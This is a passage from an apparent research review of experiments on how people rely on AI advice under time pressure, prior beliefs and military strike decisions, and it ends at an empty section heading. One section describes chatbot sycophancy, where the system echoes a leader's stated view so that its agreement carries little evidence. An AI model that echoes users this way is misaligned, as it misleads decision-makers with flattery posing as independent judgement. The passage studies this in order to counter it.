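When the AI was right, regular users (people who opened the chat at least twice) still answered 71.3% of questions correctly under the deadline, compared with 32.6% for participants working alone. Asking a reliable system for help therefore looks like a good response to a deadline, though people who chose to use the chatbot may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

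The design makes it hard to separate automation bias from confirmation bias. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the answer many people would have thought of themselves. Someone who typed "ten cents" after consulting it may have trusted the chatbot, or may have accepted its answer because it matched their own guess. The chatbot clearly had some influence, because people did worse with wrong advice than with none. But the rates of 75% and 80% probably overstate that influence, since many of the same people would have made the same mistake alone. Recording people's first answers before they opened the chat would have helped separate the two biases.

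The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often too. They therefore relied on the AI more selectively, rather than distrusting it in general. The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback caused the difference.

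Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time constraints and another in which they relied on it less. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time limits and financial incentives affected people's use of AI advice differently depending on the kind of explanation that came with it.

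### From a countdown to a crisis

Participants in these experiments faced time pressure but no danger. In a simulated fire evacuation that Robinette and colleagues reported in 2016, participants faced an apparent physical threat. Students followed robots away from the fire exits, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The same article describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

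These results suggest that danger does not reliably make people take over from a machine. To show that danger makes people more trusting, an experimenter would need to compare people in danger with people who faced the same choice calmly. A student looking for a way out of a building is also in a different position from a minister reading an assessment in a guarded room, where the danger is mostly to other people.

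The experiments also leave out fatigue. Participants in Rastogi's first experiment finished in an average of 27 minutes. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists in ordinary practice feel pressed by their caseload rather than by a fixed countdown. The same is probably true of officials in a long crisis. A duty officer on the fifth night of an alert may have enough time to check an alarm but be too tired to do it properly.

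Participants also did not bear responsibility for serious consequences. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they paid a bonus to encourage accuracy, but the bonus was one dollar, while a leader could be blamed for a war. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some reason to hope that higher stakes would make leaders more careful, but its participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right. During a crisis, a leader may have to make the next decision before learning whether the last assessment was correct. Exercises could give leaders that feedback before a crisis.

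The biggest difference from a real crisis may be that participants judged students they had never heard of and had no earlier commitments to defend. By the time an AI system reports that an adversary is about to attack, a leader may have read a month of intelligence reports, made public threats and argued with allies about what the adversary wants. Even if staff put the AI's assessment at the top of the briefing, the leader will already have formed a judgement. Cao's study is therefore probably the better guide to a crisis that builds slowly, and Rastogi's first experiment to an unexpected alarm.

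## Experiments on prior beliefs and AI advice

Leaders approach AI advice with beliefs about the case at hand, such as whether the adversary is bluffing, and beliefs about AI in general, such as whether systems like this one are usually right. These two kinds of belief lead to different mistakes. A leader who is convinced that an attack is coming will tend to accept a false alarm and dismiss a correct all-clear, while a leader who admires AI will tend to accept whatever the system reports.

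Researchers have studied beliefs about the case at hand by choosing tasks on which people have their own views. These tasks involve teachers' contracts, escape routes and diagnoses rather than wars.

### Stereotypes and a teacher's score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants acted as members of a school board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

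Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest learned that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows how many people followed the score by dropping the teacher who scored 4. The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Teacher has a Dutch name | Teacher has a Moroccan name |
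| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 (605 citizens) | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Study 2 (904 citizens) | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3 (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In the first study, people followed the algorithm no more often than the consultants, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias. Their test compares an algorithm with an equally good human adviser, so it doesn't measure whether people relied on the algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. If anything, the participants look too sceptical of it. If "95% accurate" meant that the score was right about 19 teachers out of 20, a few lines from a personnel officer should rarely have outweighed it. Yet about 80% of participants dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. They may not have believed the figure, or thought that a number doesn't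 measure what matters in a teacher.

The second study added a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants dropped her in about 47 of 383 cases when she had this name, compared with 35 of 409 when she had a Dutch name. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which counts just differences in the direction the researchers predicted. When the researchers left out people who had misread the task, the rates were closer, at 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

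The study found no evidence that stereotypes affected participants' use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the consultants' advice. When the score came from consultants, the Moroccan name raised the share who dropped the teacher from 6.2% to 12.9%. When it came from the algorithm, the share rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The two increases do not differ significantly, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. It therefore provides some evidence of selective adherence to advice in general, but very little for the algorithm alone.

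The design also leaves open whether people were reacting to the advice at all. Only the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan name, so the results cannot distinguish people who would have dropped El Amrani whatever her score from people who believed the score because it fitted a stereotype. American experiments by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, come closer to isolating the effect of the advice. Members of the public followed an algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In Kentucky court records, Stevenson found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. These were real decisions by people with authority, but the judges may have known things about the defendants that the records did not show.

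The third study took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. In this study, civil servants dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher significantly less often than the Dutch one, and followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants.

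Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. In support, the 498 participants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms followed the two sources at similar rates (6.9% and 8.8%). Civil servants answering a survey from a government-owned panel may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Because officials and citizens answered at different times, the study doesn't show that officials are less biased, but it suggests that a notorious failure can make a whole government more sceptical of algorithms. A cabinet that nearly went to war over a false alarm the year before might similarly doubt the next one.

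### Advice that contradicts experience

A professional's belief usually contains some real knowledge, unlike a belief about how well someone teaches based on their surname. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to cut off suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police officers which location fitted police experience. For example, officers expected cash-machine robbers to escape by motorway, so a recommendation to wait near the motorway would seem more natural to them.

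Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the location they were likely to favour. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 5.26 for these recommendations and 4.73 for the others. When the AI explained its reasoning, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98, but explanations had no significant effect overall. Even the other recommendations scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

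The effect on what officers did was probably small. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the AI by about 28%, and a welcome recommendation raised trust by about 0.38 points. If a welcome recommendation affected officers' choices only through trust, it raised the odds of following by only about 10%. An officer who drove to the motorway as the AI advised might have gone there anyway. One group of officers received no recommendation and could have shown how often this happened, but the researchers left this group out because it did not test their hypotheses.

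Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern among mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants trusted and accepted a mock AI's recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses. People who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them. This could be sensible, since people should give advice less weight when their own estimates are more precise. But people can claim expertise without being accurate. A president who has met the adversary's leader five times may feel like an expert on that leader's intentions and still misjudge them.

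Neither experiment can show that people were wrong to trust advice more when it matched their beliefs, since the leader in the missile example was right to do the same. The police experiment had no correct location, so it cannot show whether the officers' trust changed too much.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analyzes transcripts of real meetings in which caseworkers discussed whether the government should intervene in a family. Caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low risk scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they were unlikely to change their decision to match it, explaining that the algorithm overemphasized historical data and lacked information about the family's circumstances.

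The same thing could easily happen in a national security meeting. Officials could dismiss an unwelcome assessment by pointing out that the system has not seen the latest cable, and they might be right. But raising that objection only against unwelcome assessments is a sign of confirmation bias, because the system also lacks the cable when it agrees with them. Researchers could look for this in transcripts by comparing how often a group mentions the same weakness after welcome and unwelcome assessments.

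### When the person and the machine are both wrong

Prior belief can also do harm when a leader accepts the advice. If a leader wrongly expects an attack and the system wrongly reports one, neither corrects the other. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* calls this false confirmation and cites a study in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases accounted for two thirds of all errors.

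False confirmation can happen even when a doctor is unbiased, because agreement gives a person no reason to reconsider. Agreement should raise confidence less when the person and the system tend to make the same mistakes. If analysts and a system trained on their past reports both mistake an enemy exercise for an invasion, the system's agreement adds little evidence. Such a system may also be especially persuasive. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites another study in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI that made other kinds.

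The paper's own evidence comes from 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers selected cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. For each additional percentage point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

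This could reflect confirmation bias, but a person who gave every AI estimate the same weight of 0.39 would produce the same figure. If that person first estimated 40% and the AI estimated 50%, the final answer would be 43.9%, which is 6.1 points from the AI's. If the AI estimated 60% instead, the final answer would be 47.8%, which is 12.2 points away, twice as far even though the person gave the advice the same weight.

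To address this problem, the researchers ran a second test that separated close advice from distant advice. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, compared with 0.25 for the expert's own estimate. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the expert's. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24).

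The choice of cases probably exaggerates this difference, because the test left out final answers that were nearly right. For example, if the true figure is 20%, an expert who first says 50% and then adopts the AI's correct figure drops out of the analysis, while one who moves only to 40% stays in. This makes distant advice appear less influential than it was. The test counted close advice only if it was wrong, so experts who followed it stayed in the analysis.

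Experts also had some reason to doubt AI estimates that were far from their own. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and much less reliable on the rest, so a large gap could be a sign that the AI's estimate was wrong.

The researchers expected the 10-second countdown to increase confirmation bias. Instead, the figure, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They interpret this as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure, but report no test of whether the difference exceeds chance. If experts gave all advice a constant weight within each condition, that weight would be 0.35 without the countdown and 0.44 with it. The result may therefore be just another measure of the experiment's earlier finding that experts relied more on the AI when rushed.

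Research on decisions without AI has mostly found the opposite. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and a visible timer increased confirmation bias in legal judgements, though time pressure had no significant effect on software testers. One possible explanation is that rushed investigators can rely only on their theory of the case, while rushed pathologists with an AI can use the number it gives them. An experiment could test this by giving some rushed people advice from a machine, others the same advice from a person, and others no advice.

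### Confidence after agreement

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, recorded people's first answers and their confidence in them, which many of the other experiments did not. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree with the participant in four cases and disagree in the other four.

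People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed but fell by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. They also took longer to decide when it contradicted them. Whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

The researchers acknowledge that automation bias alone could explain how often people switched diagnoses. They see evidence of confirmation bias in the confidence ratings because they expect an even-handed person's confidence to fall about as much after contradiction as it rises after agreement. Bayes' rule does not support that expectation. The second rating was about the final diagnosis, which people could change before giving that rating.

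Suppose two people think the AI is right 70% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name either of the two wrong diagnoses. One starts out 50% sure of one diagnosis and the other 80% sure, and each considers the remaining two equally likely. The table shows what they should do.

| | AI agrees | AI names another diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% sure at first | Keep the diagnosis, now 82% sure | Switch to the AI's diagnosis, 61% sure |
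| 80% sure at first | Keep the diagnosis, now 95% sure | Keep the diagnosis, now 59% sure |

On average, unbiased people's confidence should rise by about 24 percentage points after agreement and fall by about 5 after contradiction. The participants' ratings also rose more after agreement than they fell after contradiction. Those who kept their diagnosis despite contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, and those who switched gained 0.24. Both changes match the directions in the table. The participants may still have been biased, but unbiased people could have given similar ratings.

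To measure the bias, the researchers would have needed to ask people how likely they still thought their original diagnosis was and how reliable they thought the AI was. They also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the results cannot show whether people switched too often or too rarely.

### Telling bias from reasonable doubt

Even unbiased people trust advice more when it matches their beliefs, so this difference in trust is not enough to show bias. A teacher's surname is a better test because it carries no information about teaching and so gives people no good reason to read a score differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study, which used surnames, therefore had the best chance of identifying bias, but its result was barely significant.

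A leader who doubts a warning of a rare event can look stubborn but be reasonable. Suppose an attack happens on one night in 1,000, and a warning system detects 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 10% of quiet nights. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, so the leader is right to stay calm. Becoming 90% sure of an attack would ignore how rare attacks are, an error that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls base rate neglect. It is the opposite of the confirmation bias in Rastogi's formula, because the person gives the prior belief too little weight rather than too much.

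*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also notes that AI systems tend to favour outcomes that were common in their training data. A system trained on decades of peace may therefore report too often that nothing is happening. A leader who trusts its warnings more than its reports of calm could be responding sensibly to this weakness, even if an observer sees only a tendency to believe bad news.

An experiment with officials could separate these possibilities by assigning the prior belief at random. Half the officials would read a file suggesting that an adversary is bluffing, and the other half would read an equally persuasive file suggesting that it is preparing to attack. Everyone would then estimate the probability of an attack and the reliability of a warning system, see the same report from that system, and estimate the probability of an attack again. Bayes' rule gives the second estimate each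 official should reach from their own initial estimates.

The experiment would need to show each official several reports, some welcome and some unwelcome, because one answer cannot distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias or general caution. An official who changes their view too little after unwelcome reports but far enough after welcome ones shows confirmation bias. One who changes it too little after both is too cautious about advice in general, and one who changes it too much after both shows automation bias.

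### Attitudes to AI in general

A week before Beck and colleagues' experiment on checking emissions figures, 1,230 of the 2,784 participants answered six questions about their general attitudes to AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. People who favoured AI accepted more of its wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more of the correct figures. The link between favourable attitudes and lower accuracy held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

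The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes with scepticism, such as a habit of checking details, might explain the result. The test also favoured sceptics because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. A participant who rejected all seven would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all.

Enthusiasts could do better than sceptics if the system were more accurate. For example, a sceptic might accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% of wrong suggestions but rejects only 20% of right ones. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% of them correctly and the enthusiast 69%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the sceptic still judges 70% correctly, but the enthusiast judges 79% correctly. Choosing sceptics to check a warning system therefore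 makes sense only if the system is poor or if missing its errors is much worse than rejecting its correct reports. Accepting a false report of a missile attack may well be that much worse than rejecting a true one.

The quality of the first three suggestions did not affect how people treated the rest, although experience should change a prior belief about a system's reliability, such as a general attitude to AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already hold firm beliefs about AI that a few examples cannot change, or may judge each suggestion on its own. If the beliefs are firm, a minister's opinion of AI before a crisis could matter more than the system's performance in its first few days.

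### When a chatbot repeats the leader's view

In most of these experiments, the advice did not depend on what the person had said, but a chatbot's advice can, because chatbots tend to echo their users. Bengio and colleagues describe this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy.

The more often the chatbot echoes the user, the weaker its agreement is as evidence. Suppose a leader is 80% sure of an attack and tells the chatbot so. The chatbot sometimes repeats the leader's view and otherwise makes its own assessment, which is right 90% of the time. The table shows how sure the leader should be after reading its answer.

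| How often the chatbot echoes the user | Chatbot agrees that an attack is coming | Chatbot disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 97% | 31% |
| Half the time | 87% | 31% |
| Nine times in ten | 81% | 31% |
| Always | 80% | never happens |

The more often the chatbot echoes its user, the less informative its agreement becomes. Its disagreement remains fully informative, because the chatbot disagrees only when it has made its own assessment. A leader using a sycophantic chatbot should therefore take disagreement very seriously and mostly ignore agreement, but a leader with confirmation bias will do the reverse. Arguing with the chatbot until it agrees makes things worse, because the leader replaces an informative answer with one that is nearly uninformative.

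When the AI agreed with participants in the self-diagnosis experiment, it was following a script that repeated the diagnosis they had just chosen, so its agreement contained no information about the patient. Participants' confidence still rose by almost one point out of seven. They had no way of knowing about the script, whereas a leader who has just typed an opinion into a chatbot has reason to suspect that it is repeating that opinion. The experiment used recorded messages rather than a live chatbot, so it shows how this kind of agreement affects people but not how often real systems produce it.

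People may give too much weight to advice that only repeats an existing opinion, even when they could correct for the repetition. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gained confidence from redundant opinions that agreed with theirs, while discounting independent opinions that conflicted. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that biased AI systems can amplify people's own biases, and that interacting with AI can do this more than interacting with other people.

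A leader's staff can test a chatbot for sycophancy before relying on it. Two aides could give it the same evidence in separate conversations, one claiming to be convinced that an attack is coming and the other that the adversary is bluffing. If the chatbot agrees with both, its agreement with the leader is very weak evidence that the leader is right. When staff ask the real question, they should leave the leader's opinion out of the prompt and any background memo they paste in.

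## Experiments on decisions to use force

Most participants in the experiments so far risked little more than a small bonus or a wrong answer on paper, whereas an officer who approves a strike on an AI system's recommendation may kill people. Some research on algorithm aversion suggests that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, so soldiers deciding whether to attack might be slow to act on a machine's advice. One large study of military personnel found this reluctance. In two other experiments with simulated drone missions, however, people usually changed their minds about who was an enemy when a robot disagreed with them.

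### Strikes recommended by AI and by intelligence officers

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to choose targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes in hypothetical scenarios. The intelligence came from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, and some scenarios involved much more collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) than others.

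*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers' description of the project, left the outcome open. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limitations and who would answer for its mistakes.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers, especially when collateral damage was high. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

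A lower approval rate is an error only if the advice was good enough to follow. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are genuine. An officer who approves 60 genuine targets and no false ones has used the system very well. Another who approves 48 genuine targets and 12 false ones has approved the same number but picked no better than chance. A researcher would need to know how reliable the AI was compared with the human analysts before calling either officer averse to algorithms.

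The wider gap at high collateral damage is also open to more than one explanation. Shereshevsky notes that the laws of war prohibit civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An officer might apply that rule roughly as follows, approving a strike only if:

chance that the target is genuine × value of hitting it > expected harm to civilians

Suppose the officer thinks human analysts' targets are genuine 90% of the time and the AI's 80%. If the expected harm to civilians is half the value of hitting a genuine target, the officer should approve both. If the harm is 85% of that value, the officer should approve only the human analyst's target. The officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but the source of the advice affects the decision only when many civilians are at risk. So the result doesn't prove that higher stakes reduced anyone's trust in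 AI. The officer's lower estimate of the AI's accuracy may still reflect algorithm aversion if the AI is as accurate as the analysts.

The finding of no automation bias has the same limit as in the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts, because both compared AI with human advisers. Participants could have approved too many of the strikes recommended by each, even if they approved fewer of the AI's.

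Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. One reader of the Schneier on Security post wondered whether this had changed their behaviour, given reports that Israeli operators approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

### What more information changed

The first experiment gave participants little information about why the AI had chosen a target. The second added three pieces of source data to the strike scenarios, a form of "explainable AI", which shows users what a recommendation is based on. Shereshevsky reports that the added detail eliminated the gap between AI and human sources.

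Participants may have trusted the AI more once they could see its reasons. They may also have stopped caring who had compiled the evidence, because they could judge it for themselves. An officer who sees an intercepted call, a drone photograph and an informant's report all pointing to the same house has less need to ask whether a person or a program put them together. If an explanation simply makes people trust the AI, they will accept more of its false alarms too, but if it helps them judge the evidence, they should reject more of them.

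Shandler and colleagues believe the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. Researchers could test this directly by including some recommendations whose source data contained a visible flaw and counting how many people noticed it. Because participants received the explanations in a separate experiment, some other difference between the two groups might also account for part of the change. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no significant effect on officers' trust overall.

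Source data can also mislead when it is incomplete. Another reader of the same post, who said they had worked with military analysts, pointed out that people shown a system's inputs cannot tell whether they are seeing all of them. A president who receives three pieces of evidence for an attack would need to ask how many pieces the system had searched and whether any contradicted those three.

### Who approved strikes

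According to the same readers' discussion, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Technological literacy was related to how certain people were of their decisions.

The link with vengefulness looks like selective adherence, since a recommendation to strike would suit someone who already wanted to strike, but a vengeful officer might approve the same strike on anyone's advice, or on none. To show that vengefulness affects how officers use AI, researchers would need to find that it raises approval more for targets recommended by the AI than for those recommended by human officers.

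### Reversing a judgement about who is an enemy

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe experiments in which people were much more willing to follow a machine. Participants flew 12 simulated drone missions in which they had to destroy enemies and spare civilians. On each mission they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which one it had carried.

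Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then gave its own view, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as a fallible partner programmed to process this kind of image, but it actually disagreed at random with half of the first answers. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike.

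| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

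The reversal rates include people who had been wrong at first and were right to change. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, random advice led the students to give up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. The same calculation for the online participants gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, but these figures are doubtful because in the researchers' own statistical model, people in both experiments gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

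Reversing a decision could be sensible given what participants believed. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer and thinks the robot is right 75% of the time should be only 33% sure after the robot disagrees. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly when they knew almost nothing about it.

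Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might reasonably have concluded that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty, but this would have been hard to work out. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student on about four of the 12 missions, and this one disagreed on six. Even after the last mission, six disagreements made a useless robot only about twice as likely as a good one. Unlike Skitka's students, participants had no gauge to check, so this may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski's stricter definition. The result is still a warning for a leader who gets a new system during a crisis, with no record of its past errors and no way to learn which of its reports were true.

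People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it from the start. Among the students, they had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. People who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to switch. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and in the online experiment people reversed 65.1% of their answers when the machine's advice appeared in a text box, compared with 67.9% when it came from a humanoid that spoke and gestured. This suggests that text from an AI could sway a minister nearly as much as a lifelike machine would.

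In both experiments, participants were less likely to reverse a judgement that people were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies, so the robot could dissuade them from killing more easily than it could persuade them to kill. *Black Box Warfare* concerned approval for attacks, where the same reluctance would make people less likely to follow advice. A leader might also be harder to persuade when an AI reports an attack and implies retaliation than when it advises waiting. That caution would protect against a false alarm, but could be dangerous if the system wrongly reported that there was no attack.

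### When soldiers can see the target

Participants in Holbrook's experiments had to rely on a fading memory. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested what happens when people can look at the evidence themselves. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing an unknown person, and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent.

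Some clips had labels like those from an AI program that recognises objects, which could be correct or incorrect, and others had no labels. This experiment had right answers; for example, shooting was right when someone aimed a rifle at the patrol and wrong when the person held a camera or a phone.

Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. Help would have been useful, since in one set of clips trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person carried a camera than when they carried a rifle.

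Dobos and colleagues think that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. They had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The labels had no significant effect in blurrier footage either, which is some evidence against the idea that people turn to AI as soon as they can't see clearly. However, a gunner can still see a blurred figure. A head of state deciding whether missiles are in the air usually has only reports from other people and systems, and in that respect is more like Holbrook's participants.

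### What officers say would earn their trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes an October 2023 survey in which he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges directly about their trust in AI. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military chooses its generals and admirals from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affected the ratings.

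The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference between versions | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- |
| The most civilian deaths, rather than 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
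| Maximum precision, rather than moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, rather than none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy, rather than some human control | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence, rather than carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, rather than medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, equal to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did which other countries had it. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the technology was meant to carry out strikes. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

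The officers may have disliked any weapon that kills many civilians. Every version of the technology used AI, so the ratings cannot show how much of the distrust was of the AI itself. The officers also rated a technology used in the field rather than advice to a leader. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply to decisions about strategy, and suggests that other researchers could test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

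Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed future officers for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They questioned the common assumption that young soldiers will readily trust AI. According to Lushenko's later article, the cadets opposed handing decisions entirely to machines, and their trust depended partly on whether the use of AI complied with domestic and international law.

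However, officers' support for AI may not depend on their trust in it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the difference between trusting a system and the system deserving that trust. Lushenko said senior officers had learned to support systems they did not trust, because military leaders describe AI as the key to staying ahead of an adversary. A general who says in a survey that AI needs strict oversight might still recommend buying it and later act on its advice.

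People may also underestimate how much advice affects them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none described following the robot blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. They may well have reached those conclusions independently, but people swayed by the robot could have given the same reasons afterwards.

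### Why the results differ

The results of *Black Box Warfare* and Holbrook's experiments could both be true of the same person, although they appear to contradict each other. An officer might, for example, reverse 60% of first judgements when an AI disagrees and 75% when a human colleague does. If the AI is as reliable as the colleague, it has too little influence relative to the colleague, but it may still have far too much for its real accuracy. Shandler and colleagues measured something like the difference between the two rates, and Holbrook and colleagues measured something like the 60%. Holbrook's participants had no human adviser, so nobody knows whether they would have followed a person even more often.

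The studies also gave participants different information about the AI's accuracy. Lushenko's officers read how precise each system was and trusted the more precise ones more. Dobos's trainees heard that the labels might be wrong and seem to have disregarded them. Holbrook's participants also heard from the robot that it was fallible, yet they followed its advice. A general warning about errors therefore doesn't reliably produce the right amount of trust. Leaders need to know how often a system is wrong and in which situations.

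None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk. Israeli personnel judging strikes on a realistic system could draw on training and knowledge of real operations, and may have imagined facing an inquiry if they made a mistake, whereas Holbrook's students were earning course credit. That difference could explain some of the soldiers' caution, but the groups also differed in age, nationality and experience, and no experiment varied the stakes while holding the people and the task constant. The studies were also not designed to test the effect of a deadline. Participants in the drone missions could take as long as they liked to answer, so their willingness to follow the robot did not depend on time pressure.

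One experiment could settle much of this. It would give officers advice for and against striking, some from an AI and some from a colleague with the same record of accuracy. The officers would record a first answer before seeing the advice, as participants did in experiments on identifying aircraft that included West Point cadets. The researchers would know which targets were genuine and set a deadline for half of the decisions.

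Even if officers distrust AI, they could approve many more strikes with it. Shereshevsky argues on theoretical grounds that the greater danger of these systems is the number of targets they produce. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Officers who approved 90% of the analysts' targets would authorise 90 strikes a year, while officers so wary of the AI that they approved only 45% of its targets would authorise more than 8,000.

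## Familiarity with AI and the aircraft identification experiments

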